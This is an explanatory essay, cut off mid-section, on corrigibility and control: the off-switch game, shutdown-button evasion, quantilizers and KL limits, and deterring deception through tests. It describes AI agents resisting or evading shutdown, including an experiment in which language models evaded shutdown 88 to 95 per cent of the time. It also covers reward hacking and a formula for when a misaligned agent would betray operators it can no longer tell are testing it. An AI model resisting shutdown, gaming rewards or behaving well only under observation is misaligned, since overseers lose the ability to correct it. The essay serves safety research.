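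Arbital gives the payoffs as symbols, but invented numbers make the choice easier to follow. Suppose the AI's full effort is worth 100 if it optimises the right function and 0 if it optimises a wrong one, and people acting without the AI would achieve an outcome worth 60.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂, or to U₃ | 50 |
| Split the effort between U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
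| Shut down and leave matters to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then optimise it | 100 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down willingly, even though people are much worse at optimising than it is. With that row, the AI can do better by avoiding shutdown, and it doesn't need to learn much for this to be true. If further evidence would let it pick the right function with probability q, avoiding shutdown is worth 100q, which is more than 60 when q is above 0.6, and q starts at 0.5. Good's theorem, which explained why the robot had a reason to listen to the human, now implies that the AI has a reason to stop her from cutting its research short.

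According to Arbital, making the AI believe that it cannot find out which function is right would not save the scheme, because this also removes the reason for deference. If human behaviour carries no information about the right function, neither does a human's decision to press the button. An AI whose doubts no observation could settle would maximise the probability-weighted average of the remaining functions and treat that average as a fixed goal.

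Arbital uses T for the goal that an AI would have after taking in all the evidence it can reasonably get. An AI that can predict T will resist shutdown as much as an AI that had T as its goal from the start. It will also resist changes to its prior or its learning rule, since those changes would lead it to a goal other than T.

### Disabling the switch first

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw part of this problem. They note in their conclusion that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

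For the robot with a best guess of 1 and σ = 2, acting at once is worth 1. If it could find out U for certain, without loss, it would act only when U is positive, which is worth 1.396. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth the same, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. But if she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 1.306. In the original game, this robot tolerated a good deal of human error because its only alternative was to act without knowing U. If it can learn U elsewhere without loss, any human error is a reason to disable the switch. With a 5 per cent error rate, the robot goes back to waiting for her only if using the other source involves a loss of more than 0.09.

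Russell replies to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published as Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He treats "do nothing and keep observing" as one more action that the AI can propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it. If it might do harm, for instance by using up scarce resources, the AI cannot be certain that people will allow it, so it has a reason to ask. This is correct if the human is rational, but when the human is fallible, an AI that is confident enough of the value of observing will observe without asking, as it would with any other action.

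*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reaches a similar conclusion about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot maximises a human's payoff while inferring what that payoff is. The result that the robot defers assumes the game happens once, the human is rational and giving feedback doesn't lower her payoff. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce robots that do not defer. The essay also finds a class of nearly corrigible behaviour that might still prevent the worst outcomes, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

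### If learning reaches the truth

The best reply to Yudkowsky's argument starts with why the AI refuses to shut down. It expects to serve people's real preferences better than they would without it. If it is right, shutting it down would be a mistake, and its refusal is no more sinister than a self-driving car's refusal to hand control to a toddler. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and more capable systems ought to have fewer of those. Arbital's example is alarming because what people want is not among the AI's three candidates. If the AI gave the true preference some prior probability, it could learn that preference from evidence, and the problem of deference would seem to disappear.

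Russell makes much the same point in the exchange. On his reading, Yudkowsky's AI ends up certain of something terrible, which could only happen if its designers had given every decent alternative zero probability. The blog's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it asks, is told "red", and makes red paperclips. Russell objects that no sensible prior would leave only the colour uncertain.

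He also argues that a small error in the prior need not be disastrous. If the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what a perfect AI could give them, which is probably far more than they would manage unaided. He rejects the complaint that learning values only moves the difficulty up a level, because someone who cannot guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a correct algorithm for finding it.

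Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doubts that anyone can state a rule that works. He also says the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, and then acts on a probability-weighted average of the values it still considers possible. He worries that under any rule people know how to state, that average will be far from what they value.

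The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what follows if value learning succeeds. Arbital accepts that if designers could specify a prior that reliably led to human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked, and it would not need an off switch. But people wanted the off switch in case the learning went wrong, and an agent that defers only until it has finished learning gives no protection against a faulty way of learning. The reply therefore shows that full updating is harmless when value learning succeeds, but designers still have to make it succeed.

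Making systems more capable doesn't solve this problem either, even if capable systems make fewer mistakes. More capability helps an agent correct its beliefs about facts that its model can express. But if the model can't represent some human concern, the agent can predict people's behaviour very well and never count its neglect of that concern as a mistake.

Uncertainty could still give designers time to improve the prior if the agent is far from finishing learning. In any case, they should inspect what an agent has learned before giving it much power. How much time they have depends on the fourth step of the argument, because an agent that plans far enough ahead may begin to resist early.

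### When every protest counts as a mistake

A prior of zero leaves the agent with a false belief and also does further harm. Suppose Alice dislikes the hotel Rob has picked, but Rob's model gives that possibility zero probability. Rob allows that her answers may be wrong, but is unsure how often. It gives a 90 per cent probability that she is a reliable judge of her own tastes, who answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent probability that she is an unreliable one, who answers wrongly 40 per cent of the time. Her errors are independent given her reliability.

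Alice says no. Rob is certain that she would like the hotel, so he can only interpret her "no" as an error, and an unreliable judge is twenty times as likely to make an error as a reliable one. His probability that she is unreliable rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. After a second refusal it is 98 per cent, and after a third it is 99.9 per cent.

The table compares this Rob with one that assigns a one-in-a-million probability to Alice disliking the hotel, whether or not she is reliable.

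| Refusals so far | Prior of zero: Rob's estimate of Alice's error rate | Prior of one in a million: Rob's probability that she dislikes the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 28% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 13 | 40% | 51% |
| 20 | 40% | 99.8% |

The second Rob recovers, though slowly. When it knew that Alice was wrong only 2 per cent of the time, four refusals were enough to change its mind. Now it needs thirteen, because it uses the first few to revise its opinion of her judgement. The first Rob never recovers, and its behaviour gets worse because each refusal gives it more reason to stop consulting her. If it thinks that the hotel is worth 45 to her, its expected loss from letting her decide rises from 2.6 before she has said anything to 18 after her third refusal.

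Real agents are unlikely to assign zero probability to something as simple as a person disliking a hotel. The danger lies in concerns that nobody thought to include, and in the model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that the usual methods of inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people act optimally, or depart from optimality in one of a few simple ways. People are much more complicated than that, so all these models are misspecified. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of the problem. The question is then whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred preferences. Russell's 0.1 per cent refers to the size of the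 error in the inferred preferences, which tells designers little unless they also know how that error depends on errors in the model.

Milli and colleagues found that a cruder way of learning can be safer here. Their theoretically best robot averages over everything it believes about the human's preferences, and its actions can change if it misjudges how error-prone she is. A robot that instead adopts the single set of preferences that best fits her orders acts the same whatever level of random error it assumes. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it is also guaranteed to follow her first order if any preferences in its model would make that order the best one, subject to a technical limit on how extreme the estimate can be. Neither robot will follow an order that makes no sense under any preferences it can represent.

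Ideally, an agent would take protests as evidence that its whole way of learning about values was at fault. According to Arbital, this is hard to build because the agent can update on any evidence of a fault that it recognises, and it then expects its own reasoning to be the best guide again. The article compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has correctly predicted the choice and will be waiting there. Similarly, a corrigible agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, even after it had allowed for being wrong, and that shutting down was the only exception. Arbital offers this as a direction for research and has no worked-out design.

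### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming mistake can keep an agent from deferring even while it remains uncertain. The set-up extends the model of Milli and colleagues. The human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She knows θ, but the robot does not. A safe action is worth 1 to her. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

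The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a sign error has turned it into 2 + 52θ, and the robot does not allow for the possibility that its formula is wrong. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human does badly on average whatever she recommends.

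Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has set off on the risky path, and tries several ways of making it work.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when told to shut down | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides for itself whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Shutdown is hard-coded and the robot cannot avoid the button | Shuts down | 0.9 |
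| Shutdown is hard-coded, but there is a way round the button | Has already gone round it | Negative |
| Robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the working robot | 0 |
| Robot gets full compensation for shutting down; going round the button costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but going round the button brings a small benefit | Has already gone round it | Negative |

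The compensation in the last two rows is a version of Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference". The robot receives as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing, so it should have no preference between the two. A small incentive can then decide what it does. If the robot could gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else, the scheme would fail.

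These results don't contradict the theorem of Milli and colleagues in favour of disobedient robots, because that theorem assumes a correct posterior and here the posterior stays wrong. Carey also shows that their safeguard, a trial period of obedience, can fail if the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. The robot sees the human choose the good action, finds that its model predicts her perfectly, and performs the bad action once the trial period is over.

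Carey's example is artificial, with a single sign error and probabilities chosen to make the point, but a bad prior or wrongly valuing the future against the present could cause the same failure. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should work when everything else has failed, and so should depend on as little as possible. The proposal is a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for its makers to verify. The system must also have no incentive to remove or evade the module, even if its prior and reward function are wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework but doesn't supply one.

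### Caring about being asked

An agent might also shut down on request because it cares about requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) uses this possibility to answer a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome where its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than drop it, until he is told to drop it and his preference changes.

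People who urgently ask for a shutdown may well have seen a disaster coming, so an agent that cares about the outcome should take their request seriously as evidence. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, as Thorstad acknowledges, and it has the same weakness. An agent that already knows everything it could learn from the request gets no new reason to comply, and one like Rob attributes the request to human error.

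Thorstad's other point does not depend on uncertainty. Once someone has asked an agent to shut down, continuing means defying them, and an agent that minds defying people may prefer to shut down even if it is sure they are mistaken. In the example with invented payoffs, the fully informed AI expects 100 from continuing and 60 from shutting down. If it counts defiance as a loss of more than 40, it complies. More evidence about people's values would not weaken this motive, but greater power might, because the more an agent believes it could achieve by continuing, the more weight it must give the request in order to comply.

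In the same example, the AI continues and gets its 100 if nobody asks it to stop, so it gains 40 by preventing the request, much as Carey's robot goes around the button. Thorstad's definition of the problem also requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, so the agent would have to be averse to silencing people as well as to defying them. General respect for human preferences would cover that, but the agent would then have to know those preferences, and a misspecified model of them can again cause harm. An aversion to ignoring or blocking explicit requests would be narrower and would rely less on such a model.

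Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents not to tamper with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that this training is necessary only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore urgent warnings, and that nobody has shown that they would be. This is a fair criticism of an argument that catastrophe is likely, but it is less useful to designers who want a safeguard in case an agent's other dispositions turn out badly.

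Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Nothing important was at stake in these tests, but the models became more compliant as they learned more about what people wanted from them, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which defers less as it learns.

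## Quantilizers: limiting how far the agent optimises

Taylor's quantilizer limits how far the agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust, without making the agent defer to anyone.

Quantilization addresses specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the goal its designers wrote down but badly by the standard they had in mind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never completed the race. Most ordinary plans don't exploit a mistake in the goal, but a maximiser always picks the highest-scoring plan, which may well exploit one.

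### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, an estimate of each action's utility, and a fraction q. The base distribution gives every available action a probability, for instance the probability that a competent person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility and goes down the list until their combined base probability reaches q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits within q counts.

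Suppose a trading program can choose among four plans. Plan A makes the most money by setting off a market crash, which the designers never thought to penalise.

| Plan | Expected profit | Human trader picks it | 0.1-quantilizer picks it | Maximiser picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (causes a crash) | 900 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 300 | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 200 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| D | 100 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

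The quantilizer's tenth consists of all of A, all of B and a third of C. It earns 310 on average, compared with 131 for the human traders, and causes a crash ten times as often as they do. With q = 1 it would imitate them. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans a human trader might pick.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough outcome. One objection to satisficing is that the agent might build a maximiser to do its work, since that would be a very effective way to reach such an outcome. A quantilizer limits the probability of building a maximiser, as it does for any other action. If people would do it one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most one time in 100,000.

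### The cost bound

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Q(a) equals γ(a)/q for actions inside the top fraction q, is at most γ(a)/q for the action on the boundary, and is zero for the rest. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

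The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling an action from the base distribution. This factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Taylor also proved that no other policy achieves higher estimated utility under the same limit. Suppose designers know only that the base distribution γ has an expected cost of 1, and want a policy S whose expected cost is at most 1/q wherever the cost turns out to lie. All of the cost might sit on a single action a. Its size would then be 1/γ(a), which keeps the base average at 1, and S would have an expected cost of S(a)/γ(a). S must therefore give each action a probability of no more than γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most estimated utility under that cap because it gives the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

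The limit doesn't hold for an action with a base probability of zero, because its cost could be anything. Carey points out that this rules out guarantees for many methods that mix imitation with optimisation. If the actions form a continuum, each action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that picks the action with the best weighted score has no guarantee, however heavily the score favours imitation.

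### Whose ignorance the bound requires

The proof doesn't use the agent's belief. That belief affects how the actions are ranked, and so which ones fill the top fraction, but the inequality holds for every possible ranking.

A base distribution that tries random codes on a four-digit lock that should stay shut will open it, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses this distribution, knows the code and has a utility function that favours opening the lock will rank the right code first. But it must still pick at random from the top 1% of codes, which is 100 codes, so it opens the lock once in 100 attempts on average. Knowing more about locks would not raise that rate, because it already knows the code.

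A quantilizer's safety margin is the maximum expected cost its designers will accept, minus E_γ[c]/q. The margin doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so it cannot shrink as the agent becomes more certain. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the margin falls to zero as the robot becomes certain.

Quantilizers depend on the designers' uncertainty about costs, not the agent's. If the designers could list every cost, they would subtract the costs from the utility function and let the agent maximise the result. They also need good grounds for trusting the base distribution, because the bound on expected cost is only relative to that distribution. If the base distribution is drawn from reckless traders, a limit of ten times their crash rate still allows a very high crash rate. The base distribution must also include a range of actions, or the agent has nothing to select from.

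A quantilizer can be redescribed as an agent that is uncertain about its goal. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* treats quantilization as one case of maximising the worst score over a set of functions, as an agent might if it did not know which function was right. But the agent keeps quantilizing only if the set stays fixed. If it removed functions as evidence came in, it would end up maximising whichever one was left, and people would depend on its having kept the right one, as they do with a robot in the off-switch game that has finished learning. So the bound holds as the agent learns only if designers build in the sampling rule itself and the agent cannot replace the rule or manipulate the draw.

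### What a better ranking does

Learning can bring the agent's risk of choosing a catastrophic plan closer to the upper limit, but it cannot raise that limit. If the base distribution gives catastrophic plans a combined probability of one in a million, and q is 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The actual risk depends on how many of those plans rank in the top 1 per cent.

| Ranking | Share of catastrophic plans in the top 1% | Risk per decision |
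|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 0.000001 |
| Noisy | 10% | 0.00001 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.0001 |

The perfect ranking is perfect only by the flawed utility function, which in this example scores the catastrophic plans highly. An agent that improved from the noisy ranking to the perfect one would become ten times as dangerous while staying within its guarantee. Designers should therefore plan for the ceiling of one in 10,000 rather than the risk they measured in an early version.

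A better ranking can also lower the risk. If the agent learned that a crash would bankrupt the trading program too, the plans that cause one would drop out of the top 1 per cent. The agent also becomes more useful as it learns, because it draws from better plans. In this example, it loses the guarantee only if designers choose too small a q. At q = 0.000001, the ceiling is a probability of one, so it gives no protection.

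### Learning the base distribution

Nobody knows how to write down a distribution over everything a sensible person might do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the obvious substitute, a language model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good person would do a task. This kind of quantilizer contains one model that ranks actions and another that predicts what people would do, and learning affects the second quite differently than the first.

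Suppose the predictor imitates one person so well that it gives 99.9 per cent of the probability to the action she will take. A 0.01-quantilizer can then do something else at most 10 per cent of the time, since 0.001/0.01 is 0.1. If the predictor improves to 99.999 per cent, this limit drops to 0.1 per cent. The agent is then about as safe as she is, and little more useful. Lowering q to compensate would mean relying on the small probability the predictor gives to other actions, which may reflect the predictor's errors more than anything she might do.

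Designers could restore some spread by having the predictor imitate many people, or one person in slightly different moods and circumstances, but they would have to trust all of those variations. Even then, the probabilities alone don't show where the spread comes from. A one-in-a-thousand probability may mean that one person in a thousand would take the action, or that nobody would but the predictor has data on too few people to rule it out, and a quantilizer treats both cases alike.

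*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how serious the second case can be. If people would take catastrophic actions once in a million times but an uncertain predictor estimates one in a thousand, the maximum probability that a 0.01-quantilizer takes such an action rises from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent. This increase comes from the predictor's uncertainty, not the ranking model's.

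Their theorem concerns a close relative of quantilization that developers have widely used to train language models. The agent maximises a reward subject to a limit on its KL divergence from a base model. The KL divergence is the average, over what the agent does, of the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of doing it and the base model's. The base model in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and gives more prior probability to hypotheses with shorter programs.

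The proof relies on events that have never happened before. For any hypothesis about the demonstrators, a second hypothesis makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that they will single-mindedly pursue the agent's reward. No data collected before the event can distinguish the two. The second hypothesis needs a longer program, but only by the length needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. If these are simple, the predictor must give the second hypothesis a substantial probability. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then follow the policy that the second hypothesis predicts. Switching uses up part of the agent's KL limit, but continuing uses almost none, and the total does not depend on how harmless the real demonstrators are.

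More data helps because the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex as data accumulates. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A quantilizer is stricter than a KL limit in that it caps the probability of each action separately. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to no more than 0.01 per cent. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An agent with only a 4.6-nat limit could raise the probability of the same catastrophe to about 38 per cent, because KL divergence averages the log probability ratios and can stay within the limit even when one ratio is very large. Both limits are relative to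 the base model, so neither offers much protection against a catastrophe to which the base model wrongly assigns a fairly high probability.

To test whether real systems behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's base model. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, with a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and continuing the silence once it had begun used very little of the KL limit. With the 20-nat limit, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation.

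Ten nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent about 85 per cent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent about 89 per cent of the time. The experiment supports most of the argument, but not the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple *because* they maximise reward, since silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward.

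The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, which is zero if any of them rules the action out. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so a KL limit relative to the predictor is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators. For the same reason, a quantilizer that used this predictor would regain its original bound.

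This result is attractive, but it depends on a prior that gives the truth some probability, which was also the weak point of learned deference. Nobody has found a tractable way to approximate the predictor either. Requests for help become rare as the agent learns, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. Here that is harmless if the prior is sound, since the agent stops asking only where the plausible hypotheses have come to agree.

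### Acting more than once

The factor 1/q applies to one draw. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, the ratio for a whole sequence of actions is the product of the per-step ratios, which can reach 1/q^T. For a cost that depends on the whole sequence, the bound becomes E_γ[c]/q^T.

The lock shows how fast this can go wrong. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws a complete code has at most a one in 1,000 chance of opening the lock. If it chooses the digits one at a time instead, the base distribution gives each digit a probability of one tenth, so the top tenth contains a single digit, and an agent that knows the code picks the right one every time. Over four steps, this multiplies the probability of opening the lock by 1/q⁴, or 10,000, raising it from one in 10,000 to certainty.

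Harms that add up over time are less troublesome. If the harm at each step depends only on that step's action, and the agent's earlier choices don't affect the situations it faces, the expected total is still at most 1/q times the total under the base distribution. Harms that need several coordinated steps are harder to limit, and they include many of the harms people worry about most. A thousand copies of a trading program that each quantilize independently raise the same difficulty if a crash requires many of them to sell on the same day.

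Designers can avoid the product by having the agent draw a whole plan at once. The ceiling is then 1/q again, however long the plan is, but the agent gets only one round of selection for all the steps. For a ten-step plan and q = 0.1, the ceiling of 10 is equivalent to a factor of about 1.26 per step. The agent would also have to choose a complete policy in advance, including its responses to whatever it might observe, and would need a trusted distribution over policies.

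### Quantilizing, imitating or maximising

A quantilizer's guarantee is the best available only under certain assumptions about what the designers left out. Carey divides performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden reward, which they did not. The agent has human demonstrations whose hidden reward is assumed to average at least −k, since people may forget to mention a requirement but will usually follow it. The best strategy then depends on the range of the hidden reward.

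| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average explicit reward − k/q |
| Never below −c, but with no upper limit | Imitating or maximising | Demonstrators' average explicit reward − k, or highest explicit reward − c |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Demonstrators' average explicit reward − k |

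In the middle case a maximiser can lose at most c, so caution is less necessary. Carey proves that nothing between imitation and maximisation has a better worst case than both of them.

The last case is the most worrying for quantilizers. If some actions have large hidden benefits, those benefits can cancel out equally large hidden harms in the average. Suppose people choose equally often between an action with a hidden value of +1,000 and another with −1,000. The average is zero, which looks safe. But if the harmful action scores slightly higher on the explicit reward, a 0.5-quantilizer takes it every time and loses 1,000. If hidden benefits never exceed c, a weaker guarantee holds, with a further (1 − q)c/q subtracted, which is 9c at q = 0.1. MIRI also lists, among the weaknesses of quantilizers, settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An agent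 with broad, long-lasting effects is probably in such a setting, so the guarantee suits narrow tasks better.

Even where quantilizing is the right strategy, the choice of q matters a great deal. Suppose the explicit reward of people's actions is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and their average hidden cost, k, is 0.5. The top fraction q of these actions then has an average explicit reward of 100 − 50q.

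| q | Average explicit reward | Greatest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The best choice is q = √(k/50), which is 0.1 here. If k were 50 or more, imitation would be best. Designers therefore need a fairly good estimate of k, the average of a cost they cannot describe, and it isn't obvious how they would get one. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different remedy for specification gaming, lists the difficulty of judging what is "good enough" as quantilization's main shortcoming. If every plan with a high explicit reward earns it by exploiting a mistake in the goal, no value of q will make quantilizing worthwhile.

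*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar but more general result. Unless the written goal contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it causes a catastrophe. If the agent's capability is limited enough, however, the same imperfect goal can produce better results than people get today. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

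Carey also tried quantilization in three simulated games. In each, people provided demonstrations, and the quantilizer imitated only those that scored highest on a flawed reward. In one game, a one-legged hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel without falling over.

| Game | Flawed reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
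| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01; about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score, without a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, and not in Video Pinball, the only game for which the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey notes two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the agents had only a sample of demonstrations, and neural networks imitated the selected ones imperfectly. The top 1 per cent of the 380 Video Pinball demonstrations is only about four games to learn from.

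### Tests on language models

Recent experiments with language models concern best-of-N sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its probability under the original model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a 0.01-quantilizer.

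In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately language models answered school-level maths problems as N grew. Accuracy rose and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. They also proved that accuracy must eventually fall with some reward models, because a reward model that is accurate on typical answers may still be badly wrong about rare ones.

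If the cost is the reward model's squared error, the quantilizer's bound limits how large that error can be on the answer that best-of-N returns. Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) error on the original model's answers is 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the answer that best-of-N returns, it can be as high as 0.05 × √N, which is 0.1 for four samples and 0.5 for a hundred. At four hundred samples the limit reaches 1, the largest error possible on this scale, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

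In one set-up in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model was wrong only at the extreme high end of its scores, but these errors still made the true quality of the chosen answers fall once N was large enough. A second experiment used reward models trained to reproduce the judgements of another reward model, which stood in for the truth. Where quality declined, there was again a best value of N.

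Huang and colleagues also devised a method that avoids the decline. It samples many answers but penalises large departures from the original model when deciding which to accept. A fixed setting determines how large a departure is worthwhile, so more computation makes the selection more precise without making it more extreme. A true quantilizer has the same property, since extra samples improve its estimate of where the top fraction q begins without changing q. Best-of-N lacks this property because N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the selection.

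Selection by sampling also takes a lot of computation. It takes about 1/q samples to find one answer in the top fraction q, so a hundred samples give less than seven bits of optimisation, and twenty bits would take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that larger models with more training would probably be a better use of the computation. The essay also raises doubts about whether the original model is safe to sample from so heavily. A language model can imitate many kinds of author, and a million answers may include some in the voice of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

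*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-N by lowering the score of any answer about which the reward model seems uncertain, while leaving the number of samples unchanged. This might allow stronger selection than a quantilizer's cap, because it penalises only the uncertain answers. But the protection fails when the reward model is confidently wrong about an answer, because that answer receives no penalty.

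## Deterring deception by hiding which situations are real

Deterrence through testing works only on an agent that can't tell whether it is being tested, whereas a quantilizer's bound holds even if the agent knows everything about its situation. An agent with bad aims might behave well while people are checking on it and pursue those aims once they stop. Even software with no intelligence can do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. An agent that can't tell tests from real situations has to treat every opportunity to misbehave as a possible test.

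### How many tests deterrence needs

Suppose an agent gains 1 if it betrays its operators in a real situation and loses k if it does so in a test, because they retrain it or shut it down. The operators run n tests for every real situation. The agent looks around, and what it sees is λ times as likely in a real situation as in a test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that its situation is real are λ to n, so its expected loss from betrayal is

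(nk − λ) / (n + λ)

This is the safety margin, and it is above zero only if n is greater than λ/k.

Suppose k is 10. If the evidence doesn't favour either possibility, λ is 1, and more than one test for every ten real situations will deter the agent. If the evidence favours "real" by 1,000 to 1, the operators need more than 100 tests for every real situation. In both cases, the agent betrays them once it is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure that its situation is real.

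Evidence that is 1,000 times rarer in tests than in real situations will still appear in some tests if there are enough of them. With 100 tests per real situation, it appears in one test for every ten real situations where it appears. This just meets the threshold for deterring betrayal when being caught is ten times as bad as success is good. If the evidence never appears in a test, λ is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

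### Tests the agent cannot remember

Chen and colleagues study a developer who can punish the agent only by not deploying it. The agent is misaligned with probability π and aligned otherwise. In each episode it takes a good or bad action, but only its actions in deployment have any value to anyone.

| | Developer | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action in deployment | G | G | −1 |
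| Bad action in deployment | −1 | −1 | R |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G and R are both positive. The misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do what the developer wants, which is a deliberately harsh assumption.

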